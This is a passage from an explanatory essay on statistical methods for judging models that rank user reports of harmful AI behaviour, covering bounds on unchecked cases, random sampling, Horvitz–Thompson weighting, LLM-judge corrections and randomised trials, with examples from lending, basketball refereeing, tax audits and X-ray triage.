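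Researchers faced a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when most people had no test result. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used assumptions about untested people to calculate bounds on the share of people infected. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) assumed only the direction in which tested people differed from the rest, and found considerably narrower bounds that ruled out a fatality rate like that of flu.

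An assumption that reviewed reports are harmful more often than unchecked ones, or less often, needs its own evidence. *How many people are infected?* (2020) says that people who had ordinary PCR tests were probably infected more often than untested people, but finds signs of the opposite in Austria's mass testing. Similarly, reviewed reports could be harmful less often than unchecked ones if reviewers take the easy cases first.

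### Limiting the difference

Rambachan and colleagues provide a general way to state how far unchecked cases may differ from checked ones with the same recorded features x. They define the difference as

δ(x) = P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, X = x) − P(Y* = 1 | D = 1, X = x)

and require it to stay between a lower and an upper limit, which the analyst chooses and which may vary with x. Setting both limits to zero means there is no unrecorded cue. The widest possible limits give the worst-case bounds.

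One convenient choice is a multiple, Γ (gamma), of the rate among checked reports. If Γ lies between 0.5 and 1, unchecked high-band reports are harmful between 20% and 40% of the time. In the example, relaxing the lower limit has this effect:

| Allowed values of Γ | New model's hit rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 40% | +6 points |
| 0.75 to 1 | 34% to 40% | 0 to +6 points |
| 0.5 to 1 | 28% to 40% | −6 to +6 points |
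| 0 to 1 | 16% to 40% | −18 to +6 points |

The range in the third row only just includes the true hit rate of 28%. The limits must also hold for every kind of report. In the low band, unchecked reports are harmful only a fifth as often as checked ones, so using limits of 0.5 to 1 in both bands would put the total number of harmful reports between 970 and 1,600, but the true number is 736. If reviewers never check a kind of report, there is no checked rate to multiply by the limits.

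The framework covers the hit rate (precision), recall, the false positive rate, mean square error and calibration (whether predicted probabilities match actual rates). It also covers the curves that plot precision against recall, or recall against the false positive rate. Bounds on recall are harder to calculate because a missing outcome can change both the number of harmful reports found and the total number of harmful reports.

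Analysts can also derive the limits from data, such as a substitute outcome that exists for every report. Suppose a language model labels every high-band report, its labels match reviewers' judgments on 90% of the reports they checked, and it marks 10% of the unchecked ones as harmful. If its labels would also match on 90% of the unchecked reports, at most 20% of those reports are harmful, because it can have missed at most another 10%. The new model could then not beat the existing process. But the language model's labels may match reviewers' judgments less often on the unchecked reports, for instance if those reports contain less evidence.

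Random assignment of reports to first readers also puts bounds on the share that are harmful. That share must be at least the fraction of any one reader's reports that she passed on and that were found harmful, and at most that fraction plus the fraction she did not pass on. The generous reader in the previous section passed on all 200 of her high-band reports, and 56 were harmful, so both bounds for the high band are 28%, apart from chance.

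### What happened with Australian loans

Rambachan and colleagues applied their framework to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2% of those borrowers defaulted within five months. They assumed that applicants without a loan were at least as likely to default as borrowers with the same recorded features, then gradually raised the upper limit on Γ.

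With Γ fixed at 1, a credit score trained on past borrowers had a mean square error of 0.143. When applicants without a loan could be up to twice as likely to default, the error lay between 0.138 and 0.182. The score's AUC was 0.637 with Γ fixed at 1, but lay between 0.575 and 0.705 with an upper limit of 1.5. (These errors are surprisingly large for a 2% default rate, since predicting that nobody would default should give about 0.02. How the range widened is therefore more informative than the error itself.)

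The score also had a larger error for people with below-median incomes (0.169) than for those above the median (0.136). The two ranges did not overlap until the upper limit reached 1.69. The finding that the score is less accurate for poorer applicants could therefore be wrong only if people without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. A comparison of AUCs was much less robust. The two groups' AUCs were close to begin with, and their ranges already overlapped at an upper limit of 1.25.

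### The tipping point

The figure of 1.69 is a tipping point, the value at which a conclusion stops holding. For a ranking model, the tipping point is the share of unchecked reports that would have to be harmful for the model to match the existing process:

(existing hit rate − c × h₁) ÷ (1 − c) = (0.34 − 0.16) ÷ 0.6 = 0.30

Of the new model's 400 checked reports, 40% were harmful. The new model is better only if more than 30% of its 600 unchecked reports are harmful, which puts the tipping point at Γ = 0.75.

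That ratio is easier to judge when expressed as how often reviewers checked harmful and harmless reports. Assuming the 600 are typical of the high band's unchecked reports, the model and the existing process would tie if reviewers had checked 47% of the harmful high-band reports and 36% of the harmless ones. Even slight skill at spotting harm among reviewers would therefore be enough to cancel the model's apparent gain.

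If unchecked reports in each band of the recorded text score were harmful as often as checked ones, 14% of all unchecked reports would be harmful, compared with 34% of checked ones, a ratio of 0.41. This difference would come entirely from the score's influence on which reports reviewers checked. An unrecorded cue with a much weaker influence could still bring the ratio below 0.75.

Logs of which reports reviewers opened would help most. If reviewers had only run out of time, it would be plausible that close to 40% of the 600 unchecked reports were harmful. Suppose instead that they had opened 300 of the 600 and passed over them, but never reached the other 300. If reports arrived in no particular order, the unopened ones should resemble the 700 that reviewers opened. The model would then break even if 26% of the reports they passed over were harmful. Reviewers could judge whether 26% is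 realistic by rereading some of those reports, and checking a random sample of the 600 would estimate the overall harmful share directly.

Successful appeals prove that reviewers missed some harmful behaviour, but they are weaker evidence because people who appeal are not typical of everyone who sends a report.

### Fouls that basketball referees miss

Missed cases that are later discovered can still set an upper limit on recall. For example, after close games, the National Basketball Association reviews its referees' decisions in the last two minutes and in overtime. It assesses every foul they called, but lists incidents where they called no foul only if its reviewers consider them important.

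*Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) uses these reports to study what share of true fouls the referees called, which corresponds to recall. It takes the league's verdict as the truth. In 223 games from October 2015 to January 2016, the league listed 591 correct calls and 170 missed fouls, so the referees called 78% of the 761 known fouls.

Referees called at most 78% of true fouls, apart from sampling error. The league assesses every call, so 591 is the full count of true fouls they called, but 170 is only a minimum for the number they missed. Any unlisted missed foul would increase the total and lower the share. If the league listed only 60% of missed fouls, referees called 68% of all true fouls, and if it listed 30%, they called 51%. Guan and Zhou compared the league's reports with separate game records to check that the league had reviewed every call, and all 1,021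 fouls in those records appeared in the reports.

The reports give no useful lower limit on the share of true fouls that referees called, because they don't cap the number of unlisted fouls. Tracking data showed about 24,600 moments when opposing players came close together. If every such moment without a call had been a foul, referees would have called only 2.4% of true fouls.

Guan and Zhou warn that a second panel watching the same video for missed fouls would also tend to notice the most obvious fouls, so the league's list would look more complete than it is. A second team reading AI reports could likewise miss the same poorly documented harms as the first.

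How missed cases were found also affects what we can learn from them about a ranking. Guan and Zhou scored each close contact by how likely referees were to call a foul, based mainly on the players' positions and movements. If the league listed every missed foul, true fouls were about 12 times as common at high scores as at low ones. If it listed missed fouls in proportion to other non-calls with the same score, true fouls could be about equally common at both. The same reports are therefore consistent with the score being either very informative or almost uninformative about where fouls occur.

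In the 10,000-report example, reviewers checked all 1,000 reports that the existing process selected, so 340 is the complete number of harmful reports it found. If appeals and news coverage revealed 60 harmful reports that the process had not selected, its recall could be at most 340 out of 400, or 85%. Without such discoveries, its recall could be as high as 100%.

The same reasoning does not yet apply to the new model, because reviewers have checked only 400 of its top 1,000 reports. If they checked the whole list and found all 280 harmful reports on it, finding 60 others outside it would mean the model's recall was at most 82%.

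To show that recall is at least a certain level, the organisation needs an upper limit on how many of the unchecked reports are harmful. There are 9,000 unchecked reports, so even a small percentage of harmful ones would lower recall substantially. The existing process's recall would be 79% if 1% of them were harmful, 43% if 5% were, and 27% if 10% were.

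## Checking a random sample and running a trial

The new model beats the existing process only if more than 30% of the 600 unchecked reports on its list are harmful. The organisation can't tell this from the old records, but it can find out by checking some of the 600 now, as long as it picks them at random.

### Why a random sample works

About a quarter of the 600 reports have a convincing transcript. If reviewers chose 100 reports themselves, they would probably choose too many of these. In a random draw, every report is equally likely to be chosen, so about 25 of the 100 will have a convincing transcript. The sample will differ from the 600 only by chance, even in features nobody has thought of, and the likely size of such a difference is easy to calculate.

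Suppose reviewers check 100 randomly drawn reports and find 20 harmful. The 95% interval for the harmful share of the 600 is

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100) = 0.20 ± 0.08

or about 12% to 28%, which lies below the tipping point of 30%. With the 160 harmful reports already found, the model's hit rate is between 23% and 33%, against 34% for the existing process. The answer took a tenth of one month's review capacity.

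This result was partly luck. If exactly 20% of the 600 reports are harmful, a sample of 100 will contain 21 or fewer harmful reports only about two times in three. With 22 or more, the interval would include 30% and the comparison would be inconclusive. A sample of 200 would give a conclusive result about 97% of the time. The organisation should fix the sample size in advance, because checking one report after another until the interval excludes 30% makes a wrong conclusion more likely.

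Reviewers have to reach a finding on every report in the random sample. If they could not settle 10 of 100 sampled reports and found 20 of the other 90 harmful, the harmful share of the sample could be anywhere from 20% to 30%. Replacing the difficult reports with easier ones would bring back the bias that random sampling removed. Random sampling also does not correct reviewers' mistakes.

### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

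The organisation can combine its random checks with its earlier findings using an estimator that Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. Let πᵢ be the probability that report i gets a review. Then

estimated number of harmful reports = Σ Yᵢ ÷ πᵢ

where the sum covers the reviewed reports. This looks like the weighting used earlier on existing records, but there the analyst had to guess each report's chance of review from its recorded features. Here the organisation set the chance itself. A harmful report adds 1 ÷ πᵢ to the total with probability πᵢ and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds exactly 1, whatever cues it contains.

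Reviewers had already checked 400 of the reports on the new model's list, so each of the 160 harmful ones counts once. The other 600 each had a one in six chance of being checked, so each of the 20 found to be harmful counts six times. The estimate is 160 + 120 = 280 harmful reports, which is the true number.

The variance of the estimate is

Σ Yᵢ* (1 − πᵢ) ÷ πᵢ + Σ Yᵢ* Yⱼ* (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) ÷ (πᵢπⱼ)

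The first sum covers every report, and the second covers every ordered pair of different reports, with πᵢⱼ the probability that both get a review. For the 120 harmful reports among the 600, the first sum is 120 × 5 = 600. The second is about −119, because the draw takes exactly 100 reports, so choosing one makes each of the others less likely to be chosen. The total is 481, and its square root gives a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 22 reports. The simple formula above gives a slightly larger standard error because it doesn't account for the sample covering a sixth of the 600 reports.

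The first sum also shows that a design gives unstable estimates when harmful reports have a low chance of review. A harmful report with a 50% chance of review adds 1 to the variance, and one with a 1% chance adds 99.

### Why recall costs more

Recall depends on all 9,000 unchecked reports, 7,800 of which are in the low band. Suppose reviewers check 100 low-band reports at random and find two harmful. Each checked report represents 78 in the band, so the estimate is 156 missed harmful reports. That happens to be right, but the margin of error is roughly 200 either way. This range, from the simple formula, includes negative numbers, while an exact calculation gives a range of 19 to 549.

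Even if the organisation knew that the high band contains another 240 harmful reports, the existing process's recall could still be anywhere from 30% to 57%. To estimate the number of harmful reports in the low band to within 50, reviewers would have to check about 1,500 of the band's reports, which is one and a half months' capacity. They could spread the work over 15 months, but then the estimate would describe an average over that time.

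The organisation can choose between two lists without this total. It needs the total to know how much harm it is missing altogether.

### Dividing the checks between score bands

Sampling each score band separately usually gives a better estimate than one draw from the whole queue. For a fixed number of checks, the most precise division gives each band a share in proportion to

number of unchecked reports × √(p × (1 − p))

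where p is the harmful share of the band's unchecked reports. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. Here is how it would divide 200 checks to estimate the number of harmful reports among the 9,000:

| Division of 200 checks | High band | Low band | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw from all 9,000 | about 27 | about 173 | 131 reports |
| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 119 reports |
| Neyman allocation | 61 | 139 | 111 reports |

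The low band gets more checks because it is much larger. But reviewers check a larger share of the unchecked reports in the high band (5%, compared with under 2% in the low band) because outcomes there are harder to predict. The organisation must guess p beforehand, perhaps from a small pilot. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. If the aim is to compare the two lists, the best division is different, and all 200 checks should go to the 600 reports.

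Rare, grave harms are harder to detect with a random sample. If one low-band report in 1,000 describes a threat to someone's life, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none. Even if 300 checks found no such report, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 78 of the 7,800 reports.

Reviewers can sample more heavily where grave harm is more likely. Suppose 200 of the low-band reports mention suicide, weapons or medicines, and reviewers check 100 of these and 100 of the other 7,600. Each checked report then counts twice if it is from the first group and 76 times if it is from the second. A single unexpected case in the second group with a severity of 300 would add 22,800 to the estimated total severity. The method is still unbiased, but most months' estimates would be too low and a few would be far too high.

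### Tax audits that collect money and measure evasion

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the same two aims as a team reviewing user reports. It wants to find as much unpaid tax as it can and has to estimate how much it misses. It traditionally runs one programme that audits suspicious returns and a separate one that audits about 15,000 random returns a year. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs.

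Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A random forest predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The returns with the highest predictions go straight to audit. In the best settings, these took up 80% of the budget.
3. A formula converts the other predictions into weights. One adjustable number, α, controls how strongly the weights favour high predictions.
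4. The method groups returns with similar weights into bins.
5. Each bin gets a chance of selection in proportion to its average weight, with a minimum so that no bin's chance falls close to zero.
6. For each remaining audit, the method draws a bin and then picks a return at random from it.

The method sets each return's probability of being audited, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimator can weight each audited return by one divided by that probability. With 600 audits a year, 480 go to the returns with the highest predictions and 120 to returns drawn at random. If a bin of 5,000 returns has a 10% chance of being picked at each draw, each return in it has a probability of 120 × 0.1 ÷ 5,000, or 0.24%, and counts about 417 times in the estimate if audited. The 480 top returns are certain to be audited, so each counts once.

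Henderson and colleagues simulated this on real random audits from 2006 to 2014, with more than 10,000 returns to choose from each year. In the simulation, audit results arrived a year late, as they often do at the IRS.

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Typical total error | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
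| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for yield | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

Getting an almost unbiased estimate reduced the yield by 5% to 7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing every audit at random would have reduced the yield by 71%.

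In a typical year, though, both versions of Adaptive Bin Sampling gave an estimate further from the truth than the biased method did, because their estimates relied heavily on just 120 random audits. Averaging over several years would shrink this error but not the 16.4% bias. Another method in the study chose 10% of its audits at random and let the random forest estimate the total. It found $41.3 million with a typical error of 10.5%, but its bias was 6.1%, and nobody would know the size of that bias without a larger random sample. Henderson and colleagues consider such estimates unacceptable for many public bodies, which may be legally required to produce unbiased ones.

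They suggest content moderation as another use. An organisation that can check 1,000 reports of harmful AI behaviour a month could review the 800 highest-ranked and choose the other 200 at random, with known probabilities.

### Crash reports sampled by probability

A recent study shows what happens if the probabilities are not known. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, used a model called Jev to read police accounts of road crashes in Texas. Jev gives a probability for each of a fixed set of questions, such as whether a driver was using a phone. To test these probabilities, the researchers divided them into five ranges and set a target number of human checks for each question:

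| Jev's probability | Target number of checks |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 30 |
| 5% to 30% | 40 |
| 30% to 70% | 40 |
| 70% to 95% | 40 |
| 95% or more | 30 |

A purely random sample would have contained few cases in the middle, because under 3% of accounts fell between 30% and 70% on any question.

To save effort, the researchers repeatedly picked the account that filled the most gaps across all the questions. They then withheld 137 of the 640 chosen accounts because these might identify someone. Nobody can calculate the probability that an account ended up in the final sample, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimator no longer applies. Rafe and Das instead weighted the judgements so that the sample matched the number of accounts in each range. This assumes that the chosen accounts are typical of their range, a milder version of the assumption that random review is meant to avoid. An organisation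 that draws reports at random within each range does not need this assumption.

Unequal weights also reduce the information we get from the checks. The largest weight was 189 times the smallest, so the 2,416 human judgements provided as much information as about 1,265 equally weighted ones.

For rare events, Rafe and Das built a separate sample from keyword matches and likely cases. They never mixed it with the random sample when estimating how common an event was. The same rule is sensible for serious AI harms.

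The study also found that Jev's probabilities ranked accounts well but overstated how common events were. One reason is that Jev never returned a probability below 1%. For mentions of pregnancy, accounts given that minimum made up 80% of the expected number of cases. A model with the same floor would predict at least 78 harmful reports among the 7,800 in the low band even if there were none. Adjusting the probabilities to fit the human judgements cut Jev's calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

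### Combining a language model's verdicts with random checks

A language model can give a verdict on every report, but counting its verdicts does not give an unbiased total. Suppose it recognises 90% of harmful low-band reports and wrongly marks 5% of harmless ones. Using the formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the share it marks as harmful is

0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 6.7%

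That is about 520 of the 7,800 reports, when only 156 are harmful. Running the model on more reports would make the figure more precise but no more accurate.

Prediction-powered inference uses a small random set of human findings to measure the model's errors and subtract them. For a queue in which every report has a verdict, the general formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) becomes

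estimated harmful share = λ × (average verdict on all reports) + average of (finding − λ × verdict) on the randomly checked reports

A verdict or finding is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. λ sets how much weight the verdicts get. At λ = 0 they get none, and the estimate is the ordinary one from the random sample. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, however poor the verdicts are.

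Suppose the language model marks 24% of the 600 unchecked reports on the new model's list as harmful. In the random sample of 100, it also marks 24, but reviewers confirm only 16 of these and find four harmful reports that it missed. With λ = 1, the estimate is 24% plus an average difference of −4 points, or 20%. The margin of error is 6.7 points either way, down from 7.8 with the human checks alone. At λ = 0.6, which is close to the best value here, the margin is 5.9 points, about the same as for 175 human checks without the language model's verdicts.

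*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the language model's verdicts and human findings, which makes the human checks as informative as about 1.5 times as many. The correlation in this example is similar, but the benefit is larger, partly because the language model has judged all 600 reports, so the average verdict has no sampling error.

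The method helps less in the low band, where the organisation needs it most. With the error rates above and λ = 1, the margin of error would be more than 50% wider than with human checks alone, because false alarms far outnumber harmful reports. With the best λ, 100 human checks would give an estimate as precise as about 129 would without the method.

Search companies have a similar problem when they measure what share of the top results are relevant, which corresponds to the hit rate at k. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) estimated this share from as few as 100 searches that people had labelled and 10,000 that they had not.

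The human findings have to come from a random sample. Suppose the organisation instead used the 400 reports that reviewers had already checked. The language model reads only the text, so it might mark 24% of these as harmful too. Reviewers found 40% of them harmful, so the correction would be +16 points and the estimate for the unchecked reports would be 40%, the same wrong answer as before. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of these methods assume that sampling does not depend on earlier findings, although some newer ones relax this assumption. A learning queue picks reports according to earlier results, so its findings would need one of the newer methods.

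### What a trial adds

A random sample shows how many harmful reports are on the model's list, but not what reviewers will do with it. They may ignore it. Liu and colleagues mention an experiment in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool for matching jobseekers with training programmes and largely disregarded its advice.

In Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of one year's audits and an algorithm chose the rest. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, found that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits. Those audits also detected less evasion, by 47% in the World Bank version of the study and by 89% in the Centre for Economic Policy Research version. This gap is a reason to trust only the direction of the difference. In a trial of a review queue, the organisation should count every report each method selected,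 including those reviewers skipped. Otherwise, reviewers' choices would again determine which outcomes it sees.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of US social workers who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. For a random subset of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal from home. The trial included 4,681 cases, and the teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 29% among children whose teams could see the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

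The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so the benefit did not come from following the score. Their notes suggest that having the score let them concentrate on what the caller had said. Testing only the score's hit rate would have missed this benefit.

Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which do not depend on the teams' decisions, so they could measure harm even among children whom nobody had investigated. A company could similarly search its logs for later cases of the same dangerous answer, whether or not anyone had reviewed the original report.

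The pattern was different in another trial, in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more services and foster care for the highest-risk children, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The two trials suggest that a score can help in different ways, so an organisation cannot assume its own reviewers will respond as either group did.

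### Assigning reports or days at random

Before a trial, a model can run in "shadow mode", ranking new cases without influencing what anyone does. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024) did this with a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and planned a randomised trial to follow (*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*). Shadow mode is also a good time for random review because, before changing anything, the organisation can sample the reports on which the model and its current method disagree.

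The simplest trial assigns each report to one of two groups at random. In the example, each group would get 5,000 of the month's reports. The existing process would choose 500 from one group, the model would choose 500 from the other, and reviewers would check all 1,000 without knowing which method had chosen them. If they knew, they might look harder for harm in a report the model had ranked first.

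The trial measures both hit rates, but the gain has a 95% margin of error of about 5.7 percentage points. The 100 random checks gave a smaller margin, 4.7 points, because they added to existing findings. To have an 80% chance of detecting the true loss of six points, the trial would need about 1,850 reviews, or nearly two months. But the organisation would have done these reviews anyway, and they also show how long each method's reports take to check.

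The two groups can affect each other if they share reviewers. If the model's reports take longer to check, reviewers will have less time for the other group, and the model will look better than it is. *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference* (2023) simulates a related problem with computer servers. Each new task goes to the shortest queue, so speeding up some servers draws work away from the others, and the slower servers' performance no longer matches what it would be without the change.

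*Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier and Jónasson, 2024) shows that a larger trial can be worse at detecting an effect if staff numbers stay the same, because more people have to wait for the service being tested. Each group of reports in the trial should therefore have the same number of reviewer hours set aside for it, with reviewers assigned at random.

Another option is to switch the whole queue between the two methods on random days. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), reports the largest trial of this kind, which analysed 93,326 X-rays at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, software moved suspicious images to the front of the queue. Radiologists could see the software's markings on other days too, so the trial tested only the change in order. Assigning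 whole days reduced the influence of differences in staffing.

The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days in one group and 46 in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said in UCLH's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* that the delay came from "everything that happens next", such as scans and clinic appointments. The same could happen if reviewers confirmed dangerous answers sooner but engineers took just as long to fix them.

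The comparison is limited because radiologists eventually read every X-ray, while reviewers never reach most reports in an overloaded queue. Reports left over from one day also compete with the next day's, so a backlog from one method would carry over to the other. Switching every week or month, and excluding the first few days after each switch from the analysis, would reduce this problem.

### How long to wait for outcomes

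A trial should follow every report for the same length of time after it arrives. If follow-up ended on the same date for every report, later reports would have less time to get an outcome, and a method that reviewed reports quickly would appear to find more harm. The right length depends on the slowest outcome that matters. A reviewer's finding might take a few weeks, while a successful appeal or a repeat of the harm might take months.

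The X-ray trial followed patients until 5 June 2025, about five months after the last X-ray. Among patients with cancer whose X-ray both the software and the radiologist had found normal, the median time to diagnosis was 177 days. For X-rays taken in the final weeks, more than half of such cancers could have been diagnosed after follow-up ended. This would make missed cancers look rarer without favouring either group.

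Measuring grave outcomes also requires large trials. Woznitza and colleagues calculated that they needed 265 cancers in each group to detect a ten-day difference in time to diagnosis, which meant about 100,000 X-rays. If one AI report in 1,000 described a grave harm, an organisation receiving 10,000 reports a month would need more than four years to collect the same total of 530 cases. Most organisations will have to judge the model on more common harms and investigate the grave ones individually. Homeless Link and its partners planned a year or more of trials for StreetLink's model, which would have covered a full winter.

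### Checking weak reports while serious ones wait

An organisation that checks reports at random will spend some of its time on reports that look worthless, while people with urgent complaints wait. The cost depends on where the random checks go and which reviews they replace. In the example, the existing process's 200 low-band reviews had a hit rate of 10%, and all its reviews together had one of 34%. Moving 100 reviews to random checks would change the number of harmful reports found as follows:

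| Where the 100 random checks go | Harmful reports they find | Change if they replace low-band reviews | Change if they replace average reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 600 unchecked reports on the model's list | 20 | +10 | −14 |
| Unchecked reports in the low band | 2 | −8 | −32 |

Random checks on the model's list find nearly as much harm as the reviews they replace, and might find more. They also stop the organisation from adopting a model that would find 60 fewer harmful reports every month. Random checks in the low band are harder to justify, because they find almost nothing and the organisation has to repeat them to notice new kinds of harm. It could run fewer of them or do them in quiet weeks, as long as the sample includes reports from busy weeks too.

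Part of the objection remains despite these totals, because a displaced report might be about someone in immediate danger. The organisation can prevent this by reviewing apparent emergencies first and drawing the random sample only from the rest. The county that Grimon and Mills studied handled emergencies separately, before reports reached the teams in the trial. Adaptive Bin Sampling similarly sends the cases with the highest predictions straight to audit.

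Critics also object that random tax audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the IRS simulation, more than half of the purely random audits found almost nothing. Checking an AI report is usually less of a burden than a tax audit, but a reviewer may have to read a private conversation. Removing sensitive reports from the sample, as Rafe and Das did, protects privacy, but the sample then no longer represents those reports. It would be better to keep them in the random draw and give any that are selected to a few specially trained reviewers.

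Henderson and colleagues point out that random audits may also deter tax evasion, because nobody can be sure of escaping one. Random review might similarly deter people from using a chatbot to harass others, if they know that even a badly documented complaint could be checked, though it will not make the chatbot itself behave better. Some people with true reports, such as those who write poorly or have no transcript, can only get attention through random review.

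A trial of two review orders raises fewer objections than random checks in the low band, as long as nobody yet knows which order is better. The X-ray trial did not ask patients for individual consent. An ethics committee approved it, notices in the hospitals explained how to opt out, and one person opted out. A company could tell users on its report form that it is testing different review orders, and stop the trial early if reviewers following one order are clearly missing serious harm.

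If reviewers cannot keep up with the apparent emergencies, the objection is right, and random checks should wait until the organisation has more reviewers.
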